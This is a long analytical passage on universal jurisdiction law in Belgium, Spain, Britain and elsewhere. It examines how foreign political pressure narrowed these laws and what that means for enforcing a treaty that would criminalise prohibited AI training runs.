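A government can protect its people from foreign courts by keeping them at home or by pressing the foreign country to change its law. Belgium and Spain once had the broadest universal jurisdiction laws in Europe. Belgium repealed its law in August 2003, less than two months after the United States threatened to stop funding NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Spain narrowed its law in 2009, after cases against Israeli and American officials, and again in 2014, after a court ordered the arrest of former Chinese leaders. Both countries kept the power to prosecute crimes when a treaty obliges them to, and their courts would need that power to enforce an AI treaty.

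### The Belgian law and the Rwandan trial

Belgium passed its law to carry out its duties under the Geneva Conventions. Article 7 of the *Loi du 16 juin 1993 relative à la répression des violations graves* (1993) gave Belgian courts jurisdiction over grave breaches of the conventions wherever they happened, even if neither the suspect nor the victim had a link to Belgium. In February 1999 parliament added genocide and crimes against humanity to the law, and a clause stating that official immunity did not prevent the law from applying.

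Ordinary Belgian procedure made the law much more powerful by letting victims take a complaint directly to an investigating judge, who then had to look into it even if prosecutors disagreed. A few refugees with a lawyer could therefore open a criminal case in Brussels against another country's serving prime minister.

The first trial under Belgium's law ended on June 8, 2001, when a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans of war crimes committed during the 1994 genocide. Two were nuns from a convent where thousands of people had sought refuge, one was a university professor, and one was a businessman and former minister. The court sentenced them to between 12 and 20 years in prison. No state had any reason to object, because all four had been living in Belgium and Rwanda's new government, whose army had defeated the killers, let Belgian investigators work in the country.

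### The complaints against Sharon, Bush and Franks

In 2001, ten days after the verdict, 23 survivors of the massacre at Sabra and Shatila, two Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut, filed a complaint against Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister. A Lebanese militia allied with Israel had killed hundreds of people in the camps in September 1982, when Sharon was defence minister. An Israeli inquiry found in 1983 that he bore personal responsibility for ignoring the danger, but no court had tried him.

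The case raised the question of whether the suspect had to be in Belgium, which the 1993 law had left open. On June 26, 2002, the Brussels appeal court ruled that he did and stopped the case. On February 12, 2003, the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest ordinary court, disagreed. It held that Sharon had immunity while prime minister, as the International Court of Justice had ruled for the Congolese foreign minister a year earlier. But it let the case continue against Amos Yaron, an Israeli general, and Israel recalled its ambassador.

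By then, other people were also filing complaints under the law. *Lessons from the Belgian experience*, an article by someone who took part in these events, counts more than 40 complaints, only a few of which led to a real investigation. The accused included Yasser Arafat, Fidel Castro and Saddam Hussein. A complaint could cause trouble even if the investigation did not get far, because newspapers reported each one as if Belgium itself had charged the person.

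In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, a group of Iraqis filed a complaint over the bombing of a Baghdad air-raid shelter in the 1991 Gulf War. It named former president George H. W. Bush, retired general Norman Schwarzkopf, and two serving officials, Vice President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell. Powell complained publicly about the law that month.

### The filters of April 2003

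Belgian politicians were worried about abuse of the law before the Bush complaint, and parliament was already discussing amendments. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2003) had a text ready by April 1, and it became law on April 23. Victims in cases with no link to Belgium now had to go through the federal prosecutor instead of directly to an investigating judge. The government could also send a case to another country whose courts could handle it.

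The government soon used the new power. In May a lawyer filed a complaint on behalf of several Iraqis against Tommy Franks, the American general who had commanded the invasion, and Belgium referred it to the United States. The filters had worked as intended, because no Belgian judge would question Franks and the complaint had no realistic chance in the United States.

Members of Congress were not satisfied, and on May 9 they introduced a bill to forbid any American cooperation with an investigation or prosecution under a universal jurisdiction law. The bill, which never passed, would also have authorised the president to use "all necessary means" to help any American or ally imprisoned under such a law.

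### Rumsfeld's threat and the repeal

On June 12, 2003, at a press conference in Brussels after a NATO meeting, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, threatened Belgium. *Rumsfeld calls Belgium suits ‘absurd’* (Garamone, 2003) reported him as saying that American officials might stop coming to Brussels, and that the United States would oppose any further spending on NATO's new headquarters there until it was certain that Belgium was a "hospitable place" for the alliance.

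Human Rights Watch replied that Rumsfeld should have read the new law first, since the April amendments already guarded against misdirected cases.

When Rumsfeld spoke, Belgium's Liberals and Socialists were still negotiating a coalition after an election in May. The following week, a small Flemish nationalist party used the law against Belgium's own foreign minister, Louis Michel, for approving the sale of 5,500 machine guns to Nepal, then in a civil war. RFE/RL (2003), the American-funded broadcaster, quoted Michel calling the law and its users "mad, ridiculous, irrational, and malign". On the weekend of June 21, ten days after Rumsfeld spoke, the coalition partners agreed to limit the law to cases that involved Belgium directly.

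Parliament finished the job in a few weeks. The *Act of 5 August 2003 on serious violations of international humanitarian law* (2003) repealed the law of 1993 completely and moved its crimes into the ordinary criminal code. A Belgian court can now try someone for them in three situations:

- The suspect is Belgian or has a main residence in Belgium.
- The victim was Belgian at the time of the crime or had lived in Belgium for at least three years.
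- A rule of international law obliges Belgium to prosecute.

In the second and third situations only the federal prosecutor can start a case. The act originally allowed no appeal against the prosecutor's decision.

Another clause addressed Rumsfeld's first threat in almost the same words. It forbids the police to arrest anyone during a visit to which Belgium has officially invited them, or to which an international organisation based there has invited them under its headquarters agreement. The clause would protect an American general on NATO business from arrest. It would also protect the chief executive of an AI company that had broken a training limit, if NATO invited her to Brussels to speak about military AI.

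The act also ended most pending cases. A case that did not meet the new conditions could continue only if investigators had already taken some step in it, and if either a complainant had been Belgian when it began or a suspect now lived in Belgium. In September the Court of Cassation closed the cases against Sharon and Bush. Human Rights Watch's *Belgium* (2003) lists the remaining cases as those concerning Rwanda, the killing of two Belgian priests in Guatemala, and Hissène Habré. Belgium later pursued the Habré case as far as the International Court of Justice.

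### Surrender or correction

Human Rights Watch and five other groups blamed the repeal on American pressure, which they saw as part of a wider campaign against international justice. The prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, denied this. He said people with political agendas had used the law "in an abusive manner" and that Belgium was only correcting it.

Verhofstadt's explanation fits the April amendments well. A country of ten million people could not seriously investigate every war, and a procedure that let anyone name a head of government in a criminal complaint was bound to attract people who wanted publicity more than a trial. The amendments left the courts' jurisdiction in place and made a public official responsible for choosing the cases.

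The abuse Verhofstadt complained of is a much less convincing reason for the August repeal. The April filters had been in force for only a few weeks and had just removed the Franks case, so that abuse already had a remedy. The main new facts in June were the threat to NATO's headquarters and the complaint against Michel. Michel's case probably made the repeal easier to sell at home, but parliament could have dealt with it through the same filters. Belgium gave up the law mainly because keeping it put the headquarters at risk.

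The repeal also shows how little pressure a powerful state needs to make another country drop such a law. The United States threatened to withhold money for an office building, and the Belgian coalition gave way in ten days, without any sanctions or troop withdrawals. A government with a leading AI laboratory to protect could threaten to cut off chips, cloud services or access to the laboratory's models.

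### The treaty clause that Belgium kept

The third situation on the list comes from Article 12bis of the introductory part of Belgium's code of criminal procedure. Parliament added this article in 1986 to cover crimes that a treaty obliged Belgium to prosecute. The act of August 2003 widened it to include obligations under customary law, even though the same act narrowed the rest of the law.

Customary international law does not oblige states to use universal jurisdiction, so a parliament can abandon it without breaching any obligation unless a treaty requires that jurisdiction. Belgium would have violated treaties if it had dropped its jurisdiction over hijackers or torturers found on its soil, and the other parties could have sued it.

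Article 12bis would give Belgian courts jurisdiction under an AI treaty if the treaty required Belgium to prosecute, but not if it only allowed prosecution. The second and third clauses proposed earlier therefore use "shall". Belgium would still have to write the offence and its penalties into its criminal code, because Article 12bis provides only jurisdiction.

Prosecutors had never used the clause by 2021, according to interviews in TRIAL International's 2022 briefing paper on Belgium, so how it would work in practice is uncertain. The suspect would probably have to be present if the treaty made presence a condition, as the Torture Convention does. But Belgian judges interpret presence broadly. In 2007 the Court of Cassation held that it was enough for the suspect to have come to Belgium after the crime, even if they left before the authorities took any step. The court also held that a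 visit after the case has opened cannot create jurisdiction that was missing at the start. Because Belgium allows trials in absentia, an engineer who changed planes in Brussels a month after a prohibited training run might face trial there years later without ever returning.

The federal prosecutor can still decline a case. One permitted reason is that the courts of the suspect's own country should hear it, if they are independent and fair. Nobody can appeal against a refusal on that ground. For other refusals, the prosecutor now needs the agreement of the Brussels appeal court. The justice minister may order a prosecution but may not forbid one, so a government under foreign pressure to drop a case would have to rely on the prosecutor's caution or change the law again.

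### What Belgian courts have done since 2003

Most later trials in Belgium have concerned Rwanda. Ephrem Nkezabera, a Rwandan banker, was sentenced in his absence to 30 years in prison for his part in the genocide, but he died before his retrial. In 2019 Fabien Neretse became the first person a Belgian court convicted of the crime of genocide. He objected that genocide had not been in the Belgian code in 1994. The judges answered that it was already a crime under international law and that he could have known this.

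The Guatemalan case lasted longest. In December 2023 a court in Leuven sentenced five former Guatemalan officials to life in prison for crimes against Belgian missionaries in the early 1980s. All five were absent, and the court's jurisdiction depended on the victims' nationality.

Justice Info's *Belgian Waffling on Universal Jurisdiction* reports that Mathias Holvoet, a former member of the federal prosecutor's office, is pessimistic about seeing more cases because of the shortage of specialised police, the complexity of jury trials, and a lack of political will, for instance in cases against Israeli soldiers. TRIAL International's figures support his point about police. In September 2021 four prosecutors dealt with international crimes for the whole country, with no specialised unit, and the police team had, in theory, one French-speaking and one Dutch-speaking investigator. A team that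 small could hardly investigate an AI laboratory. Belgium kept the legal power to prosecute in 2003 but has spent very little on using it.

### The Spanish law of 1985

Spain's law was even wider than Belgium's in that it covered more than atrocities. Article 23.4 of the 1985 law on the judiciary gave Spanish courts jurisdiction over genocide, terrorism, piracy, hijacking, counterfeiting of foreign currency, prostitution offences, drug trafficking, and any other crime that a treaty obliged Spain to prosecute. It required no link to Spain. The only limit was that Spain could not prosecute suspects who had already been acquitted, punished or pardoned abroad.

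Private citizens could also bring the cases through *acción popular*, a procedure protected by the constitution. It lets any Spaniard take part in a criminal case as a prosecutor without being a victim. Human rights groups used it to take cases about crimes committed abroad to the National Court in Madrid, including the one that led to Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London.

Very few of these cases reached trial, because Spain does not try people for serious crimes in their absence. The main success was the 2005 conviction of Adolfo Scilingo, an Argentine naval officer who had come to Spain voluntarily and described throwing prisoners into the sea from aircraft.

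Judges made the first serious attempt to narrow Spain's law. In December 1999 the Guatemalan activist Rigoberta Menchú accused former military rulers of genocide against the Maya. In February 2003 Spain's Supreme Court held that the case needed some link to Spanish interests, although the law required none. The Constitutional Court overturned that decision in September 2005. It found that parliament had created an "absolute" form of universal jurisdiction, and that judges could not add conditions to it.

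This ruling encouraged further complaints and left only parliament able to restrict them. The same year, parliament added female genital mutilation to the list, but only for suspects who were in Spain. This was the first time the article had required a link to Spain, and the Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 140/2018, de 20 de diciembre de 2018* (2018) later identified it as the start of a trend.

### Gaza, Guantánamo and the reform of 2009

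In January 2009 a judge of Spain's National Court accepted a complaint over an Israeli air strike in Gaza in July 2002. The bomb killed Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and fourteen other people, many of them children. The suspects included a former defence minister, Binyamin Ben-Eliezer, and Doron Almog, the retired general who had stayed on his plane at Heathrow. The day after news of the case broke, Israel's foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, said that her Spanish counterpart had told her that Spain would change its law.

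Then, in March 2009, a Spanish group accused six lawyers from the George W. Bush administration of creating the legal basis for torture at Guantánamo Bay. American diplomats and visiting senators warned Spanish officials that the case could damage relations, according to diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published the following year. The Spanish attorney general publicly opposed the case in April.

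Spain's parliament passed the reform on November 3, 2009, with the support of both main parties, as part of a law on the organisation of court offices. The reform let Spanish courts act only if the suspect was in Spain, if there were Spanish victims, or if the case had some other "relevant link" with the country. They also had to defer to another competent country or an international court that had begun an effective investigation. The reform added crimes against humanity and war crimes to the list of crimes covered, and did not change Spain's treaty obligations.

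The reform corrected a real weakness, and its defenders could reasonably point out that other European countries required similar links, that the Supreme Court had tried to introduce them six years earlier, and that a wide majority in parliament agreed. But the timing, and Livni's announcement in particular, makes it hard to believe that Spain would have acted in 2009 without complaints from foreign governments.

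Its immediate effect was also modest. Spanish judges had already closed the Gaza case in June 2009, ruling that Israeli authorities had examined the bombing themselves. In 2011 a judge passed the case of the six lawyers to the US Justice Department. Investigations with Spanish victims continued, including one into the death of José Couso, a cameraman killed by an American tank crew in Baghdad in 2003.

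### The Chinese leaders and the reform of 2014

The case that ended the old system began in 2005, when a Tibetan support group accused Chinese leaders of genocide in Tibet. It survived the reform of 2009 because it too had a Spanish victim, the monk Thubten Wangchen, a complainant who had become a citizen. In November 2013 the National Court ordered the arrest of five former officials, including Jiang Zemin, China's former president, and Li Peng, its former prime minister.

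China protested and warned Spain that the case could damage relations between the two countries. In January 2014 the governing People's Party introduced a bill to restrict the law. On February 10 the investigating judge sent the arrest orders for Jiang and the others to Interpol, and the next day the lower house voted to take up the bill. Parliament approved it 29 days later.

According to the Socialists' later court challenge, the government's party moved so fast by introducing the text as a party bill, which did not need the expert reports required for a government bill. The committee that runs the lower house also saved time by refusing to ask the judiciary's governing council for an opinion, cutting the period for amendments to five days, and putting the bill through in a single reading.

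The new law replaced the general test of 2009 with a separate condition for almost every crime. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ley Orgánica 1/2014, de 13 de marzo* (2014), the text in Spain's official gazette, sets these conditions for foreign suspects:

| Crime | Main condition for trying a foreigner |
|---|---|
| Genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes | Habitual residence in Spain, or presence after Spain has refused extradition |
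| Torture, enforced disappearance | Spanish victim, and the suspect is in Spain |
| Hijacking | Spanish aircraft |
| Crimes involving nuclear material | None (Spanish suspects only) |
| Any other crime that a treaty obliges Spain to prosecute | Whatever the treaty lays down |

A further paragraph lets Spain try any foreigner on its territory whose extradition it has refused, if a treaty requires this.

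In Spain, only a victim or a public prosecutor can now start a case about a crime abroad, so human rights groups can no longer use *acción popular* to start one. Courts also had to shelve every pending case until somebody showed that it met the new conditions.

Spain's official justification was that a state may extend its jurisdiction into another state's territory only where a treaty or the consensus of the international community supports it. The preamble also noted that the law added crimes to the list, such as those in a new European convention on violence against women. Supporters could fairly argue that Spain was straining its diplomatic relations over warrants with little practical effect, since no Chinese leader was ever going to stand trial in Madrid.

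Critics saw Spain, in an economic crisis, giving way to China, a large buyer of its debt. Carnero Rojo's 2015 study of the change, *Crónica de una muerte anunciada* ("Chronicle of a Death Foretold"), takes its title from a Gabriel García Márquez novel. The critics have the stronger case, because the dates match the Tibetan case almost step by step and a government that only wanted a more careful law would have had no reason to avoid expert advice.

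### The cases that closed

The National Court closed the Tibetan case in June 2014. The reform also ended cases over Rwanda, Guatemala, Guantánamo and Couso's death, according to a 2025 bill to reverse it, the Grupo Parlamentario Republicano's *Proposición de Ley Orgánica para la recuperación de la justicia universal*.

At first, some judges refused to apply the new law. Their three orders, issued between March and May 2014, concerned the Couso and Guatemala cases and that of Ignacio Ellacuría, one of six Jesuit priests whom soldiers murdered in El Salvador in 1989. In the Couso case, the judge reasoned that the Geneva Conventions obliged Spain to pursue war criminals and that a treaty prevailed over an ordinary statute, but the case was closed the following year.

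The Jesuit case succeeded. The court treated the murders as terrorism, and the new law still allowed terrorism cases if a victim was Spanish, as five of the priests were. The United States had pressed Spain over Guantánamo, but it had no wish to protect Inocente Montano, a former Salvadoran colonel, and extradited him in 2017. In September 2020 the National Court sentenced him to more than 133 years in prison.

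The reform also had an unintended effect on drug cases. Spanish patrols regularly stop ships carrying drugs in international waters, often with foreign crews and cargoes bound for other countries. In the spring of 2014, judges decided that the new conditions did not cover these crews and released dozens of suspected traffickers. The Supreme Court ended the releases that July, ruling that Spain could still prosecute under a separate paragraph of the new law, which gives it jurisdiction over drug crimes at sea in the cases that treaties provide for.

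### What an AI treaty could still use in Spain

An AI development crime would fall under the last row of the table, because Spanish law does not list it anywhere else. If the treaty obliged Spain to prosecute any suspect on its territory whom it did not extradite, the suspect's presence would be enough to give Spanish courts jurisdiction. Their jurisdiction would then, oddly, be wider for this crime than for hijacking. A foreigner who hijacks a foreign plane can escape trial in Spain if no other country requests extradition, because Spain can try him only after refusing such a request. Judges could avoid that result only by applying the hijacking convention directly.

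Parliament could remove this advantage at any time by adding AI development to the list with its own conditions. It set such conditions for crimes involving nuclear material, the closest existing comparison because the laws against them are also partly meant to prevent a disaster. Spanish courts can try a foreigner for these crimes only if a treaty requires a trial and Spain has already refused extradition.

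The loss of *acción popular* would matter more for AI than it did for torture. If there were no victim, only public prosecutors, whose head the government chooses, could start a case. The suspect's home country could also try to block a case by opening its own investigation. If the suspect was in Spain, the investigation would stop the Spanish case only once extradition proceedings had begun. Spain's Supreme Court could let the case continue if it found that the home country did not really intend to prosecute.

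### The Constitutional Court's ruling of 2018

More than fifty Socialist members of parliament challenged the new law in June 2014. They argued that it made universal jurisdiction unrecognisable, treated Spanish victims unequally and violated Spain's treaties. The Constitutional Court upheld the law on December 20, 2018.

The court agreed that the reform restricted universal jurisdiction. But it surveyed UN resolutions and the decisions of international courts and found no single model that states had to follow. In its view, customary international law allows states to give their judges universal jurisdiction but does not require it. The constitution does not mention universal jurisdiction, so a later parliament could remove most of what an earlier one had created.

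The court refused to strike down a statute for conflicting with a treaty, because that was not its task. But it explained that any ordinary Spanish judge can set the statute aside in a particular case and apply the treaty. The court therefore confirmed a power that the judges who resisted the reform in 2014 had claimed.

This would give an AI treaty real protection. If Spain ratified the treaty and a later government weakened the national law under pressure, a judge in Madrid could still apply the treaty's jurisdiction clause, provided it was clear enough to apply directly. The judge would also need Spanish law to define the crime and set a penalty. Parliament could repeal those provisions too, in breach of the treaty, and prosecutors would then have no crime to charge the engineer with.

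### Attempts to widen the Spanish law again

The Socialists fought the restriction of Spain's law in court, but they have led the government since June 2018 without restoring the earlier law. Pressure to restore it has come from smaller parties. The Basque nationalist party EAJ-PNV introduced a bill in August 2023, arguing that the reforms of 2009 and 2014 had distorted the original principle.

The Republican group, led by a Catalan party, followed with its own bill in October 2025. It would have removed the required links for most crimes, let human rights organisations file complaints again, and required courts to reopen the cases they had closed because of the 2014 law. Its treaty clause was broader than the present one. It covered any crime that Spain "must or may" prosecute under a treaty, so an AI treaty that only permitted universal jurisdiction would have been enough. But the bill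 still limited jurisdiction over crimes involving nuclear material to Spanish suspects.

The bill lists Belgium among the countries whose universal jurisdiction requires no national link, and cites Article 7 of the 1993 law. Belgium had repealed that article twenty-two years earlier.

Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen con el fin de* (2026) counted more than 300 proposals that lapsed when Spain's parliament dissolved in the autumn of 2026. Only bills from the regions and from citizens' petitions carry over to the next parliament, according to LegalToday's *El nuevo Congreso heredará cinco leyes autonómicas, una reforma estatutaria* (2026). The Republican group's bill came from neither, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

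## Which prosecutions governments tolerate

Belgium tried four Rwandans in 2001 without upsetting any government, but two years later it repealed its universal jurisdiction law because of complaints filed against Americans. The contrast suggests that such laws work only against people whom no powerful state protects. If so, national courts could do little about the leading AI developers, most of whom work for American or Chinese companies.

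### Who has stood trial

*The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer, 2011) surveys every universal jurisdiction complaint that Langer could find over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or torture. It starts in 1961, when Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. By mid-2010, complaints had been brought against 1,051 people, and courts had tried 32 of them.

| Accused | Complaints | Tried | Share tried |
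|---|---|---|---|
| Rwandans | 87 | 11 | 13% |
| Former Yugoslavs | 185 | 8 | 4% |
| Nazis and their collaborators | 359 | 5 | 1% |
| Afghans | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Argentines | 121 | 1 | 1% |
| Americans | 55 | 0 | 0% |
| Chinese | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Israelis | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 152 | 3 | 2% |

At the overall rate of 3 percent, there would have been about four trials among the 143 Americans, Chinese and Israelis, but there were none. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because one complaint could name a dozen people and a judge might reject it as a whole. But the reactions of the defendants' home governments support the same conclusion. In 29 of the 32 cases, the home state did not defend the accused. Mauritania, Tunisia and Argentina protested, but the Mauritanian and Tunisian defendants were absent from their trials and never went to prison. Only Adolfo Scilingo, the Argentine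 naval officer convicted in Madrid, served a sentence over his government's objections.

Langer explains the pattern by what politicians gain and lose from a trial. A trial pleases human rights groups and some voters, but few people care more about foreign atrocities than about their own jobs and security, which the defendant's government can threaten. The trials may be cheap. Belgium put the cost of its 2001 Rwandan trial at about 233,000 euros.

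Judges in these countries are independent, so politicians have to act through prosecutors or change the law. Langer compared five European countries and found that the more control the executive had over criminal cases, the more those cases targeted defendants who could cause it little trouble. Belgium and Spain let victims start cases without prosecutors, so their judges opened cases against people from powerful states, and their parliaments had to deal with the consequences.

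Two other explanations are possible, but neither seems to fit all the cases. One is that prosecutors choose the cases with the best evidence, but some of the Nazi trials took place more than forty years after the crimes. The other is that they choose crimes no other court is dealing with, but international tribunals were already trying Rwandans and Yugoslavs.

The explanation that courts try the people who live nearby is harder to dismiss. Many Rwandans and Yugoslavs had settled in Europe as refugees, while American officials usually visit for a few days. Langer replies that prosecutors also let go suspects who were within reach. In *Migration and the Demand for Transnational Justice*, written later with the political scientists Johns and Peters, he gives migration a much larger role but still argues that lower political costs make a case more likely. On either account, AI developers are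 unlikely targets, since few of them are refugees and most have a government that values their work.

### A practice that kept growing

The number of completed universal jurisdiction trials has grown, although many scholars wrote after the Belgian and Spanish reforms that universal jurisdiction was dying. *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer and Eason, 2019) extended the count to the end of 2017. Courts completed 8 trials between 1988 and 1997, 18 in the next decade and 34 in the decade after that. In that last decade, the International Criminal Court ended only seven trials for its main crimes, two of them without a judgment.

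New complaints also rose, from 503 in the decade to 2007 to 815 in the decade to 2017. This increase is much less certain than the growth in trials, because 300 of the 815 are an estimate of how many people German prosecutors were looking at in their structural investigation of Syria. Without those 300, the total would have barely changed, at 515.

Courts outside Europe also began to use universal jurisdiction. In 2014 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the police to investigate torture in Zimbabwe, although the suspects were not in South Africa. An Argentine judge issued warrants for more than twenty Spaniards over crimes of the Franco dictatorship. Spain refused to extradite them, but Argentina's requests apparently helped persuade Spanish courts to allow mass graves to be opened.

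None of this refutes the 2011 study. The expansion went unnoticed largely because the defendants were obscure and their governments were too weak to protect them or did not want to. Of everyone tried under universal jurisdiction by 2017, 65 percent had first applied for asylum in the country that tried them. According to Langer and Eason, governments had mostly stopped treating universal jurisdiction as a way to enforce the law worldwide and were using it to deny criminals a refuge. A treaty clause on suspects present in a country has the same purpose.

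*Comparing Universal Jurisdiction in Europe and in Latin America* (2024) likewise finds little appetite in either region for "pure" universal jurisdiction.

### Two trials that tested the rule

Two Nordic cases since then involved defendants from strong states. In March 2025 a Helsinki court sentenced Petrovsky, the Russian paramilitary arrested at the city's airport, to life in prison for war crimes in Ukraine. Finland had already joined NATO and closed its land border with Russia, so Moscow had few ordinary ties left to cut. Whether a state tolerates such a prosecution in its courts depends on how much the defendant's government can still take away from it.

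Sweden risked more when it prosecuted Hamid Nouri, a former Iranian prison official. Police arrested him in 2019 when he landed in Stockholm, and in July 2022 a court sentenced him to life in prison for his part in the mass execution of prisoners in 1988. While his trial was under way, Iran arrested Johan Floderus, a Swedish diplomat working for the European Union. In June 2024, Sweden let Nouri go home in exchange for Floderus and another Swedish citizen.

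Nouri's prosecution succeeded by the usual measure, since he was tried and convicted and lost his appeal, but he was later freed because his government was willing to take hostages.

### Britain gives a prosecutor the decision

In December 2009 a London magistrate issued a warrant for Tzipi Livni, who had been Israel's foreign minister during its war in Gaza the previous winter. Lawyers for Palestinian victims had applied for it without involving the police or public prosecutors. Livni cancelled her trip. The Independent reported that Israel threatened to stop official visits to Britain unless the law changed. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, phoned Livni to apologise (Bright 2009, *Livni arrest warrant will be last, insists Miliband*).

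Under section 153 of the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011*, a magistrate can no longer issue an arrest warrant to a private person in a universal jurisdiction case unless the Director of Public Prosecutions agrees. In its press release *Universal Jurisdiction* (2011), the government reasonably objected that a magistrate had needed only some information that the suspect had committed the crime, which is far less than prosecutors need to bring a case. But the justice secretary, Kenneth Clarke, also said that the change would protect Britain's ability to pursue "a coherent foreign policy".

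Livni returned three weeks after the law took effect. Someone again applied for a warrant to arrest her, and the Director of Public Prosecutions, Keir Starmer, refused it. JURIST's *UK prevents arrest of Israel ex-foreign minister* (2011) reports that he refused because the evidence was insufficient and because the Foreign Office had certified her trip as a special mission. Either reason would have been enough, so the case is little evidence of how a director would treat a well-documented complaint against an unwelcome visitor.

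The British reform was milder than the Belgian repeal because it changed neither the crimes covered nor the courts' jurisdiction. Prosecutors later brought the Nepalese colonel Kumar Lama to trial, although Nepal had protested at his arrest. The reform has lasted fifteen years, probably because it lets the authorities stop a damaging case before it becomes public.

The same trade-off would apply to an AI treaty. The consent rule covers only the offences listed in the act, so a campaign group could seek a warrant for a visiting AI executive unless parliament added the new crime to the list, which it almost certainly would. The law would then be safe from foreign pressure, but mainly because prosecutors could decline to prosecute the most powerful laboratories.

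### The African complaint

African governments have complained most persistently of selective justice. In July 2008 the African Union's leaders condemned what they called the abuse of universal jurisdiction by judges outside Africa, and asked states not to carry out the resulting warrants. They objected mainly to French and Spanish cases against senior Rwandans. That November, German police arrested Rose Kabuye, the Rwandan president's chief of protocol, at Frankfurt airport on a French warrant. Rwanda expelled the German ambassador. French judges closed the case in 2018 without a trial.

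The French court had jurisdiction because the plane that was shot down had a French crew, so the case did not rely on universal jurisdiction. Governments that feel targeted seldom care which basis of jurisdiction a judge uses, and the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to care more.

The data partly support the charge that universal jurisdiction is biased against Africans. In Langer's first survey, African nationals made up 149 of the 1,051 accused, and courts tried 14 of them, or 9 percent, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Langer and Eason found that Africans were 53 percent of the defendants tried between 2008 and 2017. They reject the charge of bias because most complaints named people from other continents and most African defendants already lived in the prosecuting country.

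Their answer is fair to the courts but doesn't resolve the complaint. Eleven of the 14 Africans tried by 2010 were Rwandans, and Rwanda's government generally wanted suspects from the 1994 genocide to face trial. Most of the officials the African Union was defending never reached court. African states can still reasonably object that an accused person's chances of being prosecuted depend on how much their government matters to Europe. They would have the same objection to an AI treaty if courts prosecuted a developer from Kenya but not the Californian laboratories.

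In 2009 the African states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, whose legal committee has debated it every year since. Governments agree that universal jurisdiction exists and should not be abused, but they still have not agreed on which crimes it covers, whether the suspect must be present, or how it relates to immunity. China has argued that states agree on universal jurisdiction only for piracy, which is one of the narrowest positions. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have to settle these points in the treaty itself.

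### Complaints against Israeli soldiers

The Hind Rajab Foundation, a pro-Palestinian group based in Belgium, has run the largest recent test of what governments will tolerate. It uses Israeli soldiers' social media posts to link them to alleged crimes in Gaza, then files complaints in the countries they visit. The Jerusalem Post's *Hind Rajab Foundation targets IDF soldiers worldwide with no prosecutions* counted complaints against at least 86 soldiers in at least 30 countries by August 2026. The authorities took substantive action against 11 of them and charged nobody.

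Belgium went furthest in July 2025, when the authorities briefly held two Israelis for questioning at the Tomorrowland music festival. L'Orient Today's *Belgium asks ICC to look at war crimes claims against two Israelis* (2025) reports that prosecutors at first said Belgian courts had jurisdiction. This was most likely the treaty-based jurisdiction that Belgium kept in 2003. Within days they sent the complaints to the International Criminal Court, as Guilbert (2025) also reports.

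Other countries did less. A Brazilian judge ordered an investigation in January 2025, but the soldier left before the police could act. Canadian authorities questioned another soldier and released him. Lithuania declined to investigate, and in September 2026 a Greek prosecutor rejected a complaint for lack of a legal basis, according to the Israeli news site Walla. In Spain, judges have opened preliminary investigations, but the Hind Rajab Foundation's *HRF Files Criminal Complaint in Spain against Israeli Soldiers* (2026) says the suspects keep leaving without being questioned. A Spanish court dismissed one complaint partly because the International Criminal Court was already investigating.

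Practical difficulties may also explain these results. A video of a demolition does not prove a war crime, and police can hardly build a case during a suspect's short holiday. German investigators had years to prepare cases against Syrians living in Germany. The Belgian case is harder to explain this way, because the authorities had the two soldiers in front of them. Passing the file to the International Criminal Court was legally defensible, but that court pursues a few senior people and is unlikely ever to charge two ordinary soldiers. For an AI offence, Belgium would have no such court and would have to either charge the suspect or openly let him go.

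Even ordinary jurisdiction has achieved little so far. London police closed an inquiry into four British nationals who had served in the Israeli army, but reportedly began re-examining it in July 2026 (The Jerusalem Post's *UK police reverse decision to close war crime probe*).

Turkey appears to be the exception. In August 2026 it issued a warrant to bring the Israeli leader Benjamin Netanyahu in for questioning, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. But Turkey had already stopped trading with Israel in 2024, and Netanyahu was not going to visit. The warrant did the Turkish government almost no harm and probably pleased its voters.

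### Aggression, a crime of state policy

Governments have been far more reluctant to let foreign courts try aggression, the crime of planning or starting an illegal war, than to let them try soldiers for killing civilians. This is because only a country's political or military leaders can commit aggression, and a court can't try them for it without ruling on whether their government should have gone to war. A court that tries soldiers for killing civilians can avoid that question.

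In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court met in Kampala, Uganda, and agreed on a definition of aggression. They attached an understanding that the new text gave no state the right or the duty to try another state's act of aggression in its own courts. The United States, which attended as an observer, had pressed for this. The understanding does not forbid such trials, and Poland and Lithuania opened investigations into Russia's aggression in 2022.

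German law explicitly treats aggression differently from war crimes. Parliament added aggression to the code of international crimes with effect from January 2017, but did not give the courts universal jurisdiction over it. They can act only if the suspect is German or the attack is directed against Germany. German prosecutors could therefore investigate Russian war crimes in Ukraine but not the decision to invade.

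Governments would tolerate prosecutions for an AI development crime less readily than for war crimes, but more readily than for aggression. A company can break a training limit without its government's knowledge, and a judge can decide whether a training run passed 10^24 FLOP without judging any state's foreign policy. But if the government had ordered or licensed the run, convicting the engineer would mean condemning the government's policy. States would probably want the same protection they gave themselves for aggression at Kampala. If Germany copied its rule on aggression, it could not prosecute an American engineer changing planes in Frankfurt unless prosecutors could show that his model was meant to be used against Germany.

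### How the United States and China would respond

In September 2025 the Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A government with that policy would see a foreign arrest over a training run in Texas as an attack on the policy.

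The United States has also punished foreign officials for much less than arresting an American. In July 2025 it imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had blocked X. It cited censorship and his role in prosecuting Brazil's former president, and lifted the sanctions that December. The same month, it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country over his part in European rules for online platforms. It has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court too.

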